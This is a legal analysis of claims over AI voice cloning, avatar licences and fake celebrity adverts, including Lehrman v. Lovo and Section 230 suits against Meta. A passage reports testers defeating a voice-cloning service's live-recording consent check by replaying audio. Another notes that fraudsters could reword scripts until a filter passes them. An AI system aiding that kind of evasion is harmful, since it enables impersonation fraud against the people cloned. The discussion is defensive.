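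Since January 2026, the Texas statute has also exempted most development and supply of AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A voice-cloning company would probably rely on this exemption, since its product imitates people rather than identifying them. Under the same amendment, a recording's presence on the internet does not by itself prove consent, unless the person put it there. The adviser posted her own webinar, so the company could argue that she had consented.

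Washington's 2017 statute would give her even less. It excludes video and sound recordings and any data generated from them, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. The state's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, is more promising. It defines health data to include biometric data, and it protects people outside Washington if a company processed their data in the state. A claimant must prove an injury to their business or property, such as lost clients. The court can triple the damages, but the increase cannot exceed $25,000. The claim would be an unusual test of the law, and a company would reply that a financial webinar has nothing to do with health.

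### Personal data under the GDPR

In the EU, the adviser's claim does not depend on the argument about voiceprints, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Her face and voice qualify because people who know her can recognise them. The company needs a legal basis for using them, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. Copying her voice for a stranger who has no permission is hard to justify on either ground.

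Article 9 adds stricter rules for "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". It covers a tool that compares voices to check a customer's identity, which usually needs explicit consent, but probably not a tool that measures a voice only to imitate it. The adviser did not necessarily make a voiceprint public by making her webinar public.

She could have more trouble if the company argues that it was only a processor, which handles data on a customer's instructions, and that the fraudster was the controller, who decides why and how to use the data. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored lawful instructions. This defence is weaker if the company kept her sample to improve its models, because it then used the data for its own purposes. In *Russmedia*, the Court of Justice treated an online marketplace as a controller of data in its adverts.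 That judgment concerns the service that publishes a fake and does not settle whether the company that generates the voice is a controller.

A company without an office in the EU may also dispute that the GDPR applies. The regulation covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, but the adviser was not the customer. If the fraudster bought the service from abroad, a court would have to decide whether cloning her voice was connected closely enough to the company's European business.

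#### Access before erasure

Under Article 15, she can ask the company for a copy of the recording and for its source, normally for free. The company has one month to answer, or up to three months for a complex case. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients of their data. If the company withholds its customer's name, she could argue that the customer was a recipient because they downloaded her cloned voice.

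The company may not know which of its files contain her voice. Searching every stored sample for a match would mean analysing many other people's voices, so she should start by giving the company the time, the script and any identifier from the advert.

She should first use Article 18 to ask the company to keep the recording but stop using it while she pursues her claim. Article 17 entitles her to erasure if the company used her data unlawfully, but deletion could destroy the evidence, so she can request it once her lawyer has a copy and the customer's records are safe. The company can easily delete a stored sample, but it may have to retrain a model to remove the sample's influence.

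#### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR covers financial loss and non-material harm, such as distress. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must prove a breach and actual harm caused by it, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year it held that fear of misuse can count as harm, and that a hacker's attack does not automatically free a company from liability. The company must prove that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused the harm. A voice-cloning company could not prove this merely by blaming the fraudster, but a record of serious consent checks would help.

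Awards can be small. In a November 2024 case about details scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of data is itself harm and suggested about €100 in damages. The adviser has a stronger case because someone used her voice to take money from her clients and other viewers.

The UK has kept nearly the same rules, and they matter more there because English law has no likeness right. A doctor with no trading reputation might struggle to prove passing off but could still claim for distress under data-protection law. The Court of Appeal held in 2025 that such claims need not meet a threshold of seriousness, though a fear of misuse must be well founded. Group claims are harder, because in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), decided under the previous statute, the Supreme Court refused to let one person claim on behalf of millions of people without proof of what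 each had suffered.

### China and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric information as sensitive and normally requires separate consent. It also reverses the burden of proof, so a company that causes harm must prove that it was not at fault. This reversal could change the result for businesses like the resellers in Yin's case, who paid nothing because the court found no fault. China's rules on deep synthesis require tool providers to prompt customers to notify anyone whose face or voice they edit and get that person's separate consent.

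India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, by contrast, does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so it would probably not cover the adviser's webinar. It provides for penalties but not compensation, and under rules from November 2025 most of its duties were due to begin only in May 2027. An Indian victim would do better to rely on the court orders that protect personality and privacy.

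### The adviser's claim in figures

The free lip-syncing program ran on the fraudster's computer, so its developers never held or analysed her face. BIPA and the GDPR could both apply to the fraudster, but there would again be nobody to pay the claim, so the voice-cloning company is the realistic defendant.

| | BIPA, adviser in Germany | BIPA, if she worked and recorded in Chicago | GDPR, adviser in Germany |
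|---|---|---|---|
| Likely sum | Nothing | $1,000 or $5,000 for collecting her voiceprint | Proven loss, plus a modest sum for distress |
| Higher estimate | Nothing | $25,000, if five separate duties each earn $5,000 | No fixed limit |
| Main obstacle | No conduct in Illinois | Proving a voiceprint and enough conduct in Illinois | Proving that the company was responsible |

The $25,000 figure counts one $5,000 recovery under each of five subsections, as the complaint against ElevenLabs does. That total is optimistic for a single cloned voice. Google, for instance, argues that the ban on profiting covers trade in biometric data, not every product made with it. The duty to get a written release applies most clearly, and one $5,000 award is about €4,300. Such sums rarely justify a lawsuit by one person, but 10,000 people with $1,000 claims could seek $10 million together. They would first have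 to find one another, which is difficult when none of them had an account with the company.

Under the GDPR, suppose the adviser can prove €6,000 in lost fees and a court would add €2,000 for distress. She can sue at home in Germany if the regulation applies. Assume a 50% chance of proving that the company cloned her voice, a 40% chance that the court then holds it responsible, and €4,000 in legal costs if she loses. Her overall chance is 20%, so on average she would lose money:

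(0.20 × €8,000) − (0.80 × €4,000) = −€1,600.

If the company's answer to her access request confirms that it cloned her voice, only the 40% question remains:

(0.40 × €8,000) − (0.60 × €4,000) = €800.

These probabilities and sums are invented, but the order of the steps would be the same with different figures. The access request costs her almost nothing and could turn a bad lawsuit into one worth bringing. If the company replies that it has no recording of her, she avoids paying for a lawsuit based on a guess, though she may want a regulator to check the answer.

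## Claims by people who licensed their face or voice

The adviser has no contract with the voice-cloning company, so she has to rely on rights that the law gives everyone. Actors who license their likeness to an avatar or voice company have a contract with a known defendant, but that contract may also permit the video they object to.

### What the actor sells

To make an avatar, companies film an actor for about half a day in front of a green screen as the actor reads from a teleprompter and shows different emotions, according to *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP in The Star.

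Actors usually grant a licence for a fixed period in return for a flat fee. The first two deals in this table come from AFP and the third from a New York Times report, *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (2025).

| Actor and buyer | Fee | Term | Fee per month | What the avatar later did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Yeates, Synthesia | €4,600 | Three years | €128 | Promoted Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup |
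| Adam Coy, MCM | $1,000 | One year | $83 | Claimed to come from the future and announced disasters |
| Scott Jacqmein, TikTok | $750 and a trip to California | One year, according to the agency that hired him | $63 | Advertised a "male performance" supplement on YouTube |

Coy's contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so the disaster videos did not breach it.

An avatar company also needs the right to pass its permission on to customers, which lawyers call sublicensing. Most of the TikTok actors who spoke to the New York Times had expected to appear only on TikTok. But their contracts allowed use by "third parties", which apparently covered CapCut, a video-editing app with the same owner. TikTok said the contracts stated their terms clearly.

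When a licence ends, the company may still have the original footage, the avatar, and a general model trained on the footage. Customers may still have the videos they made. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, writes in *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (2025) that actors can opt out at any time, and that the company then deletes their avatars. The opt-out applies to new videos, so an actor who wants old videos withdrawn needs a separate clause. An actor who wants their footage kept out of training also needs a separate clause, and it is much easier to refuse permission at the start than to remove one person from a trained model later.

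Since January 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce some vague clauses about digital replicas. In California, a clause is unenforceable only if three conditions all hold: the replica does work that the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person. An avatar company could argue that the first condition isn't met because its customers would never have hired the actor in person.

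### Avatars in propaganda and health adverts

The best-documented cases involve Synthesia, a British company that sells avatar videos mainly to businesses. In early 2023, researchers at Graphika, a firm that studies influence campaigns, described a fictitious news programme called "Wolf News" whose presenters were Synthesia avatars. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* reports that the company's terms already banned political content, but only four people enforced them. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, accepted full responsibility, and Synthesia banned the subscribers who had made the videos.

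Other actors found their likenesses in videos that supported foreign governments. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* reports that Dan Dewhirst's avatar played down Venezuela's economic problems in an invented American accent. Mark Torres, a creative director in London, told the Guardian he had never felt "so violated and vulnerable", according to Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup*. Voica told AFP that a few videos got through partly because of a gap in how the company handled polarising or exaggerated content.

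Synthesia has changed its rules several times since:

- In October 2024 it limited political content to verified enterprise customers who use their own custom avatar, as Voica explains in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* (2024). Its help page, Synthesia's *Disagreeable content*, still allows neutral videos about political history with stock avatars, which are the ones any customer can choose.
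- In March 2025 it announced a pool of shares worth $1 million for selected actors. The same post described a ban on using stock avatars in paid social media adverts.
- In April 2026 it announced that it was adjusting its filters to reject fewer legitimate videos, according to Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*. Customers can now edit and resubmit a rejected video, which they previously lost.

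The first change directly addresses what happened to Yeates and Dewhirst. The last change helps honest customers who have misunderstood a rule, but it could also let a fraudster reword a script until it passes. Synthesia could reduce that risk by reviewing accounts with repeated rejections. These are all customer rules that Synthesia can change, and an actor can normally enforce them only if the actor's own contract includes them.

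Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, had no such protection. His avatar appeared on TikTok and Instagram as a surgeon or gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. He told AFP it was "such a scam", but said his contract prevented him from getting the videos removed. Synthesia's help page bans claims of miraculous treatments, so Lee would have had a better argument if his contract had included that ban.

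Jacqmein's case is different because the advertiser apparently broke TikTok's rules. Advertisers can download avatar videos but must agree to use them as adverts only on TikTok's platforms and to keep the watermarks. The New York Times found several adverts elsewhere without the AI label. YouTube removed the supplement advert after Jacqmein complained.

Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, told the newspaper that performers who dislike how they appear probably have little legal recourse. She is right about someone like Coy, whose contract allowed almost anything. A broad licence also counts as written consent, which defeats a claim under New York's likeness statute. Jacqmein could argue that he consented only to uses that followed TikTok's terms, so an advertiser who ignored them had no permission.

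### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York whose contracts were little more than chat messages. In *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken sets out their account, which he had to assume was true at that stage of the case. In October 2019 an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, told Sage that her recordings were test scripts for radio adverts and that only people inside the company would hear them. In May 2020 another buyer promised Lehrman that his recordings would be used for "research purposes only". Sage received $400 and Lehrman received $1,200.

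Both buyers worked for Lovo, a Californian company that sold text-to-speech subscriptions. In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They found that Lovo was selling copies of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and had used Lehrman's as the default. Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned" and that sales were negligible. The actors sued in May 2024. Their complaint also accused Lovo of offering celebrity sound-alikes under names such as "Mark Zuckerpunch", according to Brittain (2024).

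On 10 July 2025 Oetken decided which claims could continue:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The chat messages plausibly contained the price and the limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | "Voice" includes a digital copy |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
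| Copyright: Sage's own recording in promotional material | Survived | Lovo had copied the recording itself |
| Copyright: training | Failed, with permission to try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright: cloned speech | Failed | Imitating a recording does not infringe it |
| Copyright: helping subscribers to infringe | Failed | No subscriber had copied the original recordings |
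| Federal trade mark law: false association | Failed | The actors sold their voices as a service and did not use them as a brand |
| Federal trade mark law: false advertising | Failed | A false claim to hold a licence does not describe the product's qualities |
| Fraud | Failed | It repeated the contract claim, and the actors had not shown an out-of-pocket loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Failed | The Civil Rights Law replaces such claims |

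New York requires a signed, written record for contracts that cannot be performed within a year. Oetken held that the messages could satisfy this rule even though Lovo's staff had used screen names, so an actor who negotiates by chat should save the whole conversation. Fiverr's standard terms also helped the actors. Buyers of voice-over work had to pay extra for commercial use, and Lovo conceded that it had not done so.

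On the likeness claim, Lovo argued that because a New York law expressly covers digital replicas of dead people, replicas of living people must be excluded. Oetken disagreed. The state's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait", so legislators did not need to mention living people.

Lovo had also begun using the voices more than a year before the lawsuit, and claimants have only one year to sue. But its software kept producing new clips, and Oetken accepted that these might count as new publications, which would restart the one-year period. That could help people who discover a clone after the first year.

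The consumer claim was based on Lovo's promise that subscribers could use the voices commercially. New York law required the actors' written consent for that use, so subscribers got fewer rights than Lovo promised and could be sued themselves. Judge Oetken let the actors bring this claim as competitors who had lost business.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim, but the court did not rule on the request. On 27 May 2026 Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code. The filing automatically stops lawsuits against the company, as its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) explains. Oetken paused the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing, and no court has decided whether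 Lovo owes the actors anything.

Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate evidently includes little or nothing for the lawsuit, which the actors brought on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo had misused. If 1,000 people shared all the assets, each would get about $245 before costs. In a liquidation, the trustee sells what the company owned, which for a voice company may include its voice models. The actors would need to object in the bankruptcy court to any sale that included models of their voices.

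### Why copyright does not cover a sound-alike

US copyright law protects sound recordings narrowly. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner controls copies and remixes of "the actual sounds fixed in the recording", but not a separate recording of other sounds, however closely they imitate the original. A tribute singer can re-record a hit in the star's exact style without infringing the copyright in the star's recording, though the singer may need permission to use the song.

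Lovo's conduct involved three acts. First, it put part of Sage's file into a presentation for investors, which reproduced the actual sounds, so that claim survived. Second, training the software also involves copying files, but Lovo may have a licence or a fair use defence, and Oetken left both questions open. Third, the software generates speech from new scripts. This speech may resemble Sage's in pitch, timbre and rhythm, but its sounds are not the ones recorded in 2019. Oetken noted that a clone could conceivably reproduce an original recording exactly, including the words, but the actors had not alleged that.

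A wider rule would cause trouble for human performers. When Oetken rejected the trade mark claim, he said that if actors owned the sound of their voice in this way, they could sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. Keeping copyright separate from rights in a voice can also help actors, as it did in Yin's case in Beijing.

### When a tool provider is liable for a customer's fraud

Lovo chose the actors' voices, named them and sold them. The adviser's case is harder because a customer uploaded her voice, and the company will say it only supplied a tool.

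She would have a stronger claim if the company had used the recording for its own business, for instance by playing the clone in a demonstration or adding it to a library for other customers. The company would then be in much the same position as Lovo. Its terms may show whether it keeps uploads for such purposes.

The main purpose of the tool also matters under the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill. A menu of celebrity voices under joke names would be useful evidence against a company that claimed to run a general cloning service.

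In most US states, someone who helps a fraudster is liable for the fraud only if they actually knew about it and gave substantial help. A company whose automated service cloned the adviser's voice among thousands of others did not know about the fraud. If she then writes to the company with the time and the script, and it keeps serving the same customer, the company will find it much harder to argue that it didn't know. Her letter asking for records should therefore also describe the fraud and ask the company to suspend the account.

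A company that advertises consent checks it does not perform may be deceiving its customers, which is another basis for a claim. In a complaint against the voice company Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America goes further, arguing that opening accounts without checking identity is an unfair practice and that letting users certify their own right to clone a voice gives no meaningful protection. A regulator could act on either deception or unfairness. The adviser would struggle to sue on these grounds herself, because she bought nothing from the company and, unlike Lehrman and Sage with Lovo, does not compete with it.

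Some claimants now argue that the tool itself is a defective product. In January 2026 a woman brought a class action against xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned a clothed photo of her into a sexualised picture. She claims negligence and defective design, according to ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk, has made a similar claim in New York.

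The theory would be harder to apply to the adviser's advert. Grok allegedly made the harmful picture and posted it on X, whereas the voice-cloning company returned an audio file to a customer, who then used it to commit a crime. The company would argue that the fraudster, not the software, caused the harm. The adviser would answer that fraud is the most obvious risk of a tool that copies any voice, and that a cheap check would have reduced that risk. Her argument is stronger if competitors already use such a check and it works.

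### Do consent checks work?

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning services using existing audio of one of its employees. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that these four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked users only to tick a box or make a similar statement.

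The other two did more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing the audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required the user to record a particular consent statement, which a fraudster with only old recordings could not easily supply without using another service to clone the voice and read the statement. Such a fraudster could therefore have used five of the six services directly.

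The test dates from March 2025, and companies may have tightened their checks since. The result can also depend on the subscription plan. In an earlier test, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* used ElevenLabs' $5-a-month plan. The company replied that its $99-a-month professional plan required a verification step called a "voice CAPTCHA", but a fraudster could avoid that step by choosing the cheaper plan.

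A fraudster can also try several services. Suppose each of six services blocks 80% of attempts, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lets the fraudster through is

1 − 0.80⁶ = 0.74, or 74%.

Checks at a few careful companies will therefore not prevent much fraud while others only require users to tick a box, which is a good reason to make a minimum check compulsory for all of them. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "consent gate", which would unlock cloning only after the speaker had explicitly agreed. The gate would be harder to bypass if the speaker had to read a new random sentence each time and the software tested whether the recording was synthetic. Someone running an open model at home could still remove the gate.

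The published tests may also matter in court, because a company that still relied on a tick-box after March 2025 would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned.

### Clauses to ask for

Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, told AFP that "broad, perpetual and irrevocable language" is a major warning sign in these contracts. The following clauses would have helped the actors above.

| Clause | What to ask for | What it would have changed |
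|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A list of permitted uses, such as staff training, and a ban on everything else, including medical, investment and political content | Lee could have objected to playing a surgeon, and Coy to announcing disasters |
| Credentials on every output | A signed content credential, plus a watermark with a code for the customer | If the watermark survived, Jacqmein could have traced the unlabelled adverts to an advertiser |
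| Access to logs | A regular list of customers and videos, and the right to have an auditor check it | It could have tested Lovo's claim of negligible sales against Lehrman's estimate of perhaps hundreds of thousands of projects |
| Withdrawal | The right to leave early and to have videos that break the rules taken down | Lee could have demanded the removal of the health adverts |
| Deletion | Deletion of the footage and the avatar by a fixed date, with no training of general models | Lehrman and Sage would have had a clear date after which Lovo could not keep their recordings |
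| Indemnity | Payment of the actor's losses and legal costs from misuse, with insurance behind it | Yeates and Dewhirst could have recovered the cost of clearing their names |
| Duty to pursue misuse | Within a few days, the company suspends the customer, tells the actor who it was and sends removal notices | Jacqmein would not have had to complain to YouTube himself |

The insurance matters because an indemnity from a company in Lovo's position would now be worth very little. The deletion date should not depend on the company going bankrupt, since clauses that end a contract because of bankruptcy are generally unenforceable under US bankruptcy law.

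Lehrman and Sage had already obtained promises about how the buyers would use their recordings, and they allege that Lovo ignored those promises. But they had not agreed on damages for a breach. A contract can set damages in advance, for example ten times the original fee for each banned video, as long as the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a penalty. The actor then does not have to prove how much work or reputation they lost because of a particular video.

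An actor without an agent who is offered $750 is unlikely to get all of this. The list of permitted uses and the duty to pursue misuse are worth pressing for first, because they would have helped in most of these cases and would put little burden on an honest company. A union such as Equity, through which Dewhirst made his case public, could negotiate the rest for many actors at once.

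## Suing the platform in the United States

The social network is the easiest defendant for the adviser to find, and it earned money from the advert. If she sues in the United States, the company will almost certainly claim immunity under Section 230, a 1996 law. Courts have still let several claims over misleading adverts continue, mostly against Meta. All the rulings below came before trial, so none awards damages to a person shown in an advert.

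### The Section 230 test

Section 230 forbids a court to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applies a three-part test, according to EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*. The statute bars a claim if:

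- the defendant provides an interactive computer service, such as a social network;
- the claim treats the defendant as a publisher;
- someone else developed the content.

A claimant can try to avoid the statute by arguing that the platform helped to create the advert, or that the claim enforces the platform's own promise. The statute also has an exception for intellectual property law, which may cover a person's right in their likeness.

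| Case | Who sued Meta | Main argument against immunity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrest | A person shown | Meta's tools shaped the adverts | Continuing; immunity still in dispute |
| Bouck | Defrauded investors | Meta's AI wrote parts of the adverts | Overcame Section 230 in March 2026, failed under securities law in June |
| Suddeth | People shown | Meta's algorithms spread the adverts | Failed in March 2026; Meta wants the amended claim dismissed too |
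| Calise | Facebook users who answered scam adverts | Meta broke its own terms | On appeal |
| Hepp | A person shown | Her publicity right is intellectual property | Overcame Section 230 in 2021 |
| Huckabee | A person shown | Meta's algorithms are its own speech | Revived on appeal in June 2026 |

Section 230 is a defence, so the platform has to prove that it applies. At the start of a case, the claimant only needs to allege facts that could put the defence in dispute. A claimant who gets past this stage can demand the platform's records, and the platform usually cannot appeal straight away. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in lawsuits over social media addiction because the appeals came too early, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026).

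### When the platform's tools help to make the advert

A platform loses its immunity for content that it helped to create or develop. In the Ninth Circuit, that means contributing materially to what makes the content illegal. Writing the false promise in a fraudulent advert would meet this test, but correcting a spelling mistake would not.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over adverts that showed him promoting fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools mixed and matched the advertisers' pictures, text and sound and optimised the result. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts let him pursue claims for negligence and misuse of his likeness. Pitts also provisionally accepted Forrest's allegation that Meta earned more from the adverts than it would have without his likeness, according to Claims Journal (2024).

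The investors in Bouck v. Meta had more detailed allegations about the tools. Fraudsters had used adverts with fake endorsements to draw them into WhatsApp groups that promoted a Chinese penny stock. Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes three tools in the complaint:

- Flexible Format chooses the pictures, layout and placement that Meta predicts will work best.
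- Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's pictures, videos, text and sound differently for each viewer.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new versions of the text, alter pictures and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

A Reuters journalist tested Advantage+ Creative by asking for an advert about making 10% a week. The tool added lines of its own, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at this stage, because the investors plausibly alleged that Meta itself had generated some of the false statements.

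Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta on the same day. John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, the Florida financial professionals, had alleged that scammers uploaded the finished material and that Meta's machine learning then found the people most likely to respond. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) calls this theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". In the court's view, the scammers alone had chosen to use Suddeth's likeness and invent his endorsement, and Meta's targeting tools were neutral because they worked the same way for honest and dishonest adverts.

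The two results may reflect differences in the complaints more than differences in what Meta did. Both groups of fraudsters bought adverts through Meta, and the group in Suddeth's case could have used the same AI tools without his knowing. He noted in his complaint that only Meta had the full facts, but he did not allege that Meta had helped to create the adverts. A person shown in such an advert therefore needs some evidence of the tools' role before the lawsuit gives them access to Meta's records.

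They also need evidence that the platform's tools contributed to the false endorsement itself. A line about living paycheck to paycheck helps to deceive an investor, but it adds little to the wrong done to the person whose face appears beside it. The platform's AI would have contributed directly if it had written "Join Sara Perkins's private group" or animated her photograph. For the person shown, Forrest's case is a better precedent than Bouck because it applied the argument about Meta's tools to a likeness claim.

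#### What Meta knew

For their claim of aiding and abetting, the investors in Bouck also had to prove that Meta knew about the fraud. General knowledge that fraudsters use Facebook was not enough. But Seeborg held that a jury could infer actual knowledge if Meta's review process had passed these particular adverts, because they were "facially ridiculous". In one, a Bank of America executive appeared to offer free training with returns of 30% to 40% a day. At 30% a day, $1,000 would grow to about $190,000 in 20 trading days.

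Meta replied that software, not a person, had reviewed the adverts. Seeborg found this answer "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. This reasoning could help a person shown in an advert who sues under California's likeness statute, which requires a knowing use. It would help the adviser less, because a reviewer who had never heard of her would have only the promised returns as grounds for suspicion.

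#### Forrest and Suddeth since those rulings

Forrest's case now depends partly on missing records of how the adverts finally looked. Meta failed to preserve them even though his lawyers had put it on notice in 2019, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). In August 2026 Pitts ordered that the jury be told to assume, for each missing record, that Meta's tools helped to create the advert. He found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm. Meta is expected to raise immunity again at a hearing by the end of the year, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026).

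In their amended complaint, by contrast, Suddeth and Perkins dropped their claims about adverts carrying Suddeth's name and headshot, and conceded that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp groups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). Meta calls the concession "fatal", because private messages between users are even further from anything Meta wrote. At a later hearing the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

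### How securities law ended Bouck

The argument that got the Bouck investors past Section 230 led to the dismissal of their case less than three months later. The obstacle was the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). In 1995 Congress had made federal securities class actions harder to bring, and claimants responded by suing under state law. SLUSA closes that route. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), it bars:

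1. a covered class action
2. based on state law
3. that alleges a misrepresentation or a deceptive device
4. in connection with the purchase or sale
5. of a covered security.

The parties disputed only the fourth element. The adverts never named the stock, China Liberal Education Holdings, and the investors argued that the adverts had only led them into chat groups. Seeborg replied that they would not have joined the groups, or bought the shares, without the fake endorsements. If the adverts mattered to the purchase, SLUSA barred the claim, and if they did not, Meta had not caused the loss. He dismissed the case on 11 June 2026 but left the investors free to sue under federal securities law.

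On 17 July Judge William Orrick dismissed two similar cases, Daigneau v. Meta and Irving v. Meta, for the same reason. The investors have appealed, according to *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026).

A federal claim would be difficult too. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, the "maker" of a false statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. Seth Oranburg, a law professor, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that a platform might qualify if its AI controls the final content. No court has decided this yet. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, doubts that the investors will try, and thinks holding Facebook liable on that basis would be difficult or impossible.

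### Would that bar stop someone who bought no shares?

A person shown in a fake cannot avoid SLUSA merely because they bought no securities. In *Dabit* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the fraud need only coincide with a securities transaction "whether by the plaintiff or by someone else". In *Troice* (2014), it added that the misrepresentation must make a significant difference to someone's decision to buy or sell. A fake endorsement that persuades viewers to buy shares could satisfy both tests.

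The other elements offer better protection:

| Element | Class action by advisers over a listed stock | The adviser suing alone over her advert |
|---|---|---|
| Covered class action | Yes | No |
| State-law claim | Yes, for a publicity right | Yes |
| Misrepresentation or deceptive device | Disputed: the core wrong is unauthorised use, but the endorsement is also false | Disputed, for the same reason |
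| Connection with a purchase or sale | Disputed: viewers bought shares, but the advisers' own loss is different | Disputed |
| Covered security | Yes | Probably not |

A covered class action is, broadly, a claim for damages on behalf of more than 50 people, or one that representatives bring on behalf of a class. One person suing over their own likeness does not meet that definition, though a court can count related lawsuits together if it handles them as one. A covered security is mainly one that trades on a national exchange. The fraudster offered the adviser's viewers places in a private investment group, which no exchange lists.

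A class of advisers who sued over a listed penny stock would face a real risk that the bar applies. They could argue that a publicity claim does not depend on any purchase, since the right protects their identity even if no viewer believes the advert. Seeborg's order gives this argument some support, because he stressed that the Bouck investors were "only injured because they purchased" the stock. But Meta would have a stronger argument for the bar if the advisers sought its profits from successful frauds or built their case on how many viewers the endorsement deceived. The advisers also could not switch to Rule 10b-5, because only people who bought or sold securities can claim damages under it.

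Suing alone is therefore safer, although it gives up the main advantage of a class action, which is sharing the cost.

### When the claim rests on the platform's promise

Calise v. Meta arose after Christopher Calise was defrauded when he bought a car assembly kit through a Facebook advert. He complained about the seller, and Facebook removed the advertiser, who returned under another name. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not bar a claim that Meta broke its contract with users, because the duty comes from Meta's promise and not from its role as a publisher.

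The claimant still has to identify a promise by the platform. In September 2025, the trial court held that Meta's statement that it would "take appropriate action" could be a promise. The users alleged that Meta courted scam advertisers and told employees to ignore known scam accounts, which would plausibly break that promise. According to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, the court also refused to enforce a clause limiting Meta's liability because the cap was so low that nobody would bother to sue. Goldman thinks the "appropriate action" statement may only reserve Meta's right to act against users.

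Meta has taken the case back to the Ninth Circuit. It argues that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). The users reply that Meta can keep scammers off the platform (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026).

The same argument failed in Bouck and Suddeth. Judge Seeborg found rules for advertisers and statements of what Meta "aim[s]" to do, but no promise of any specific action. The Suddeth complaint had not quoted the sentence containing the promise Meta allegedly broke. The Ninth Circuit's decision in Calise may settle which reading is right.

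Even if the users win, the case will be of limited help to people whose face or voice was used. They would need an account or another contract with the platform, and a loss that contract law compensates. A German user's contract may also be with the network's Irish subsidiary, under terms that differ from the American ones. Calise is more useful to a defrauded viewer, who can show a specific financial loss.

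### Is a likeness intellectual property?

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Two federal appeals courts disagree about whether those words include state publicity rights.

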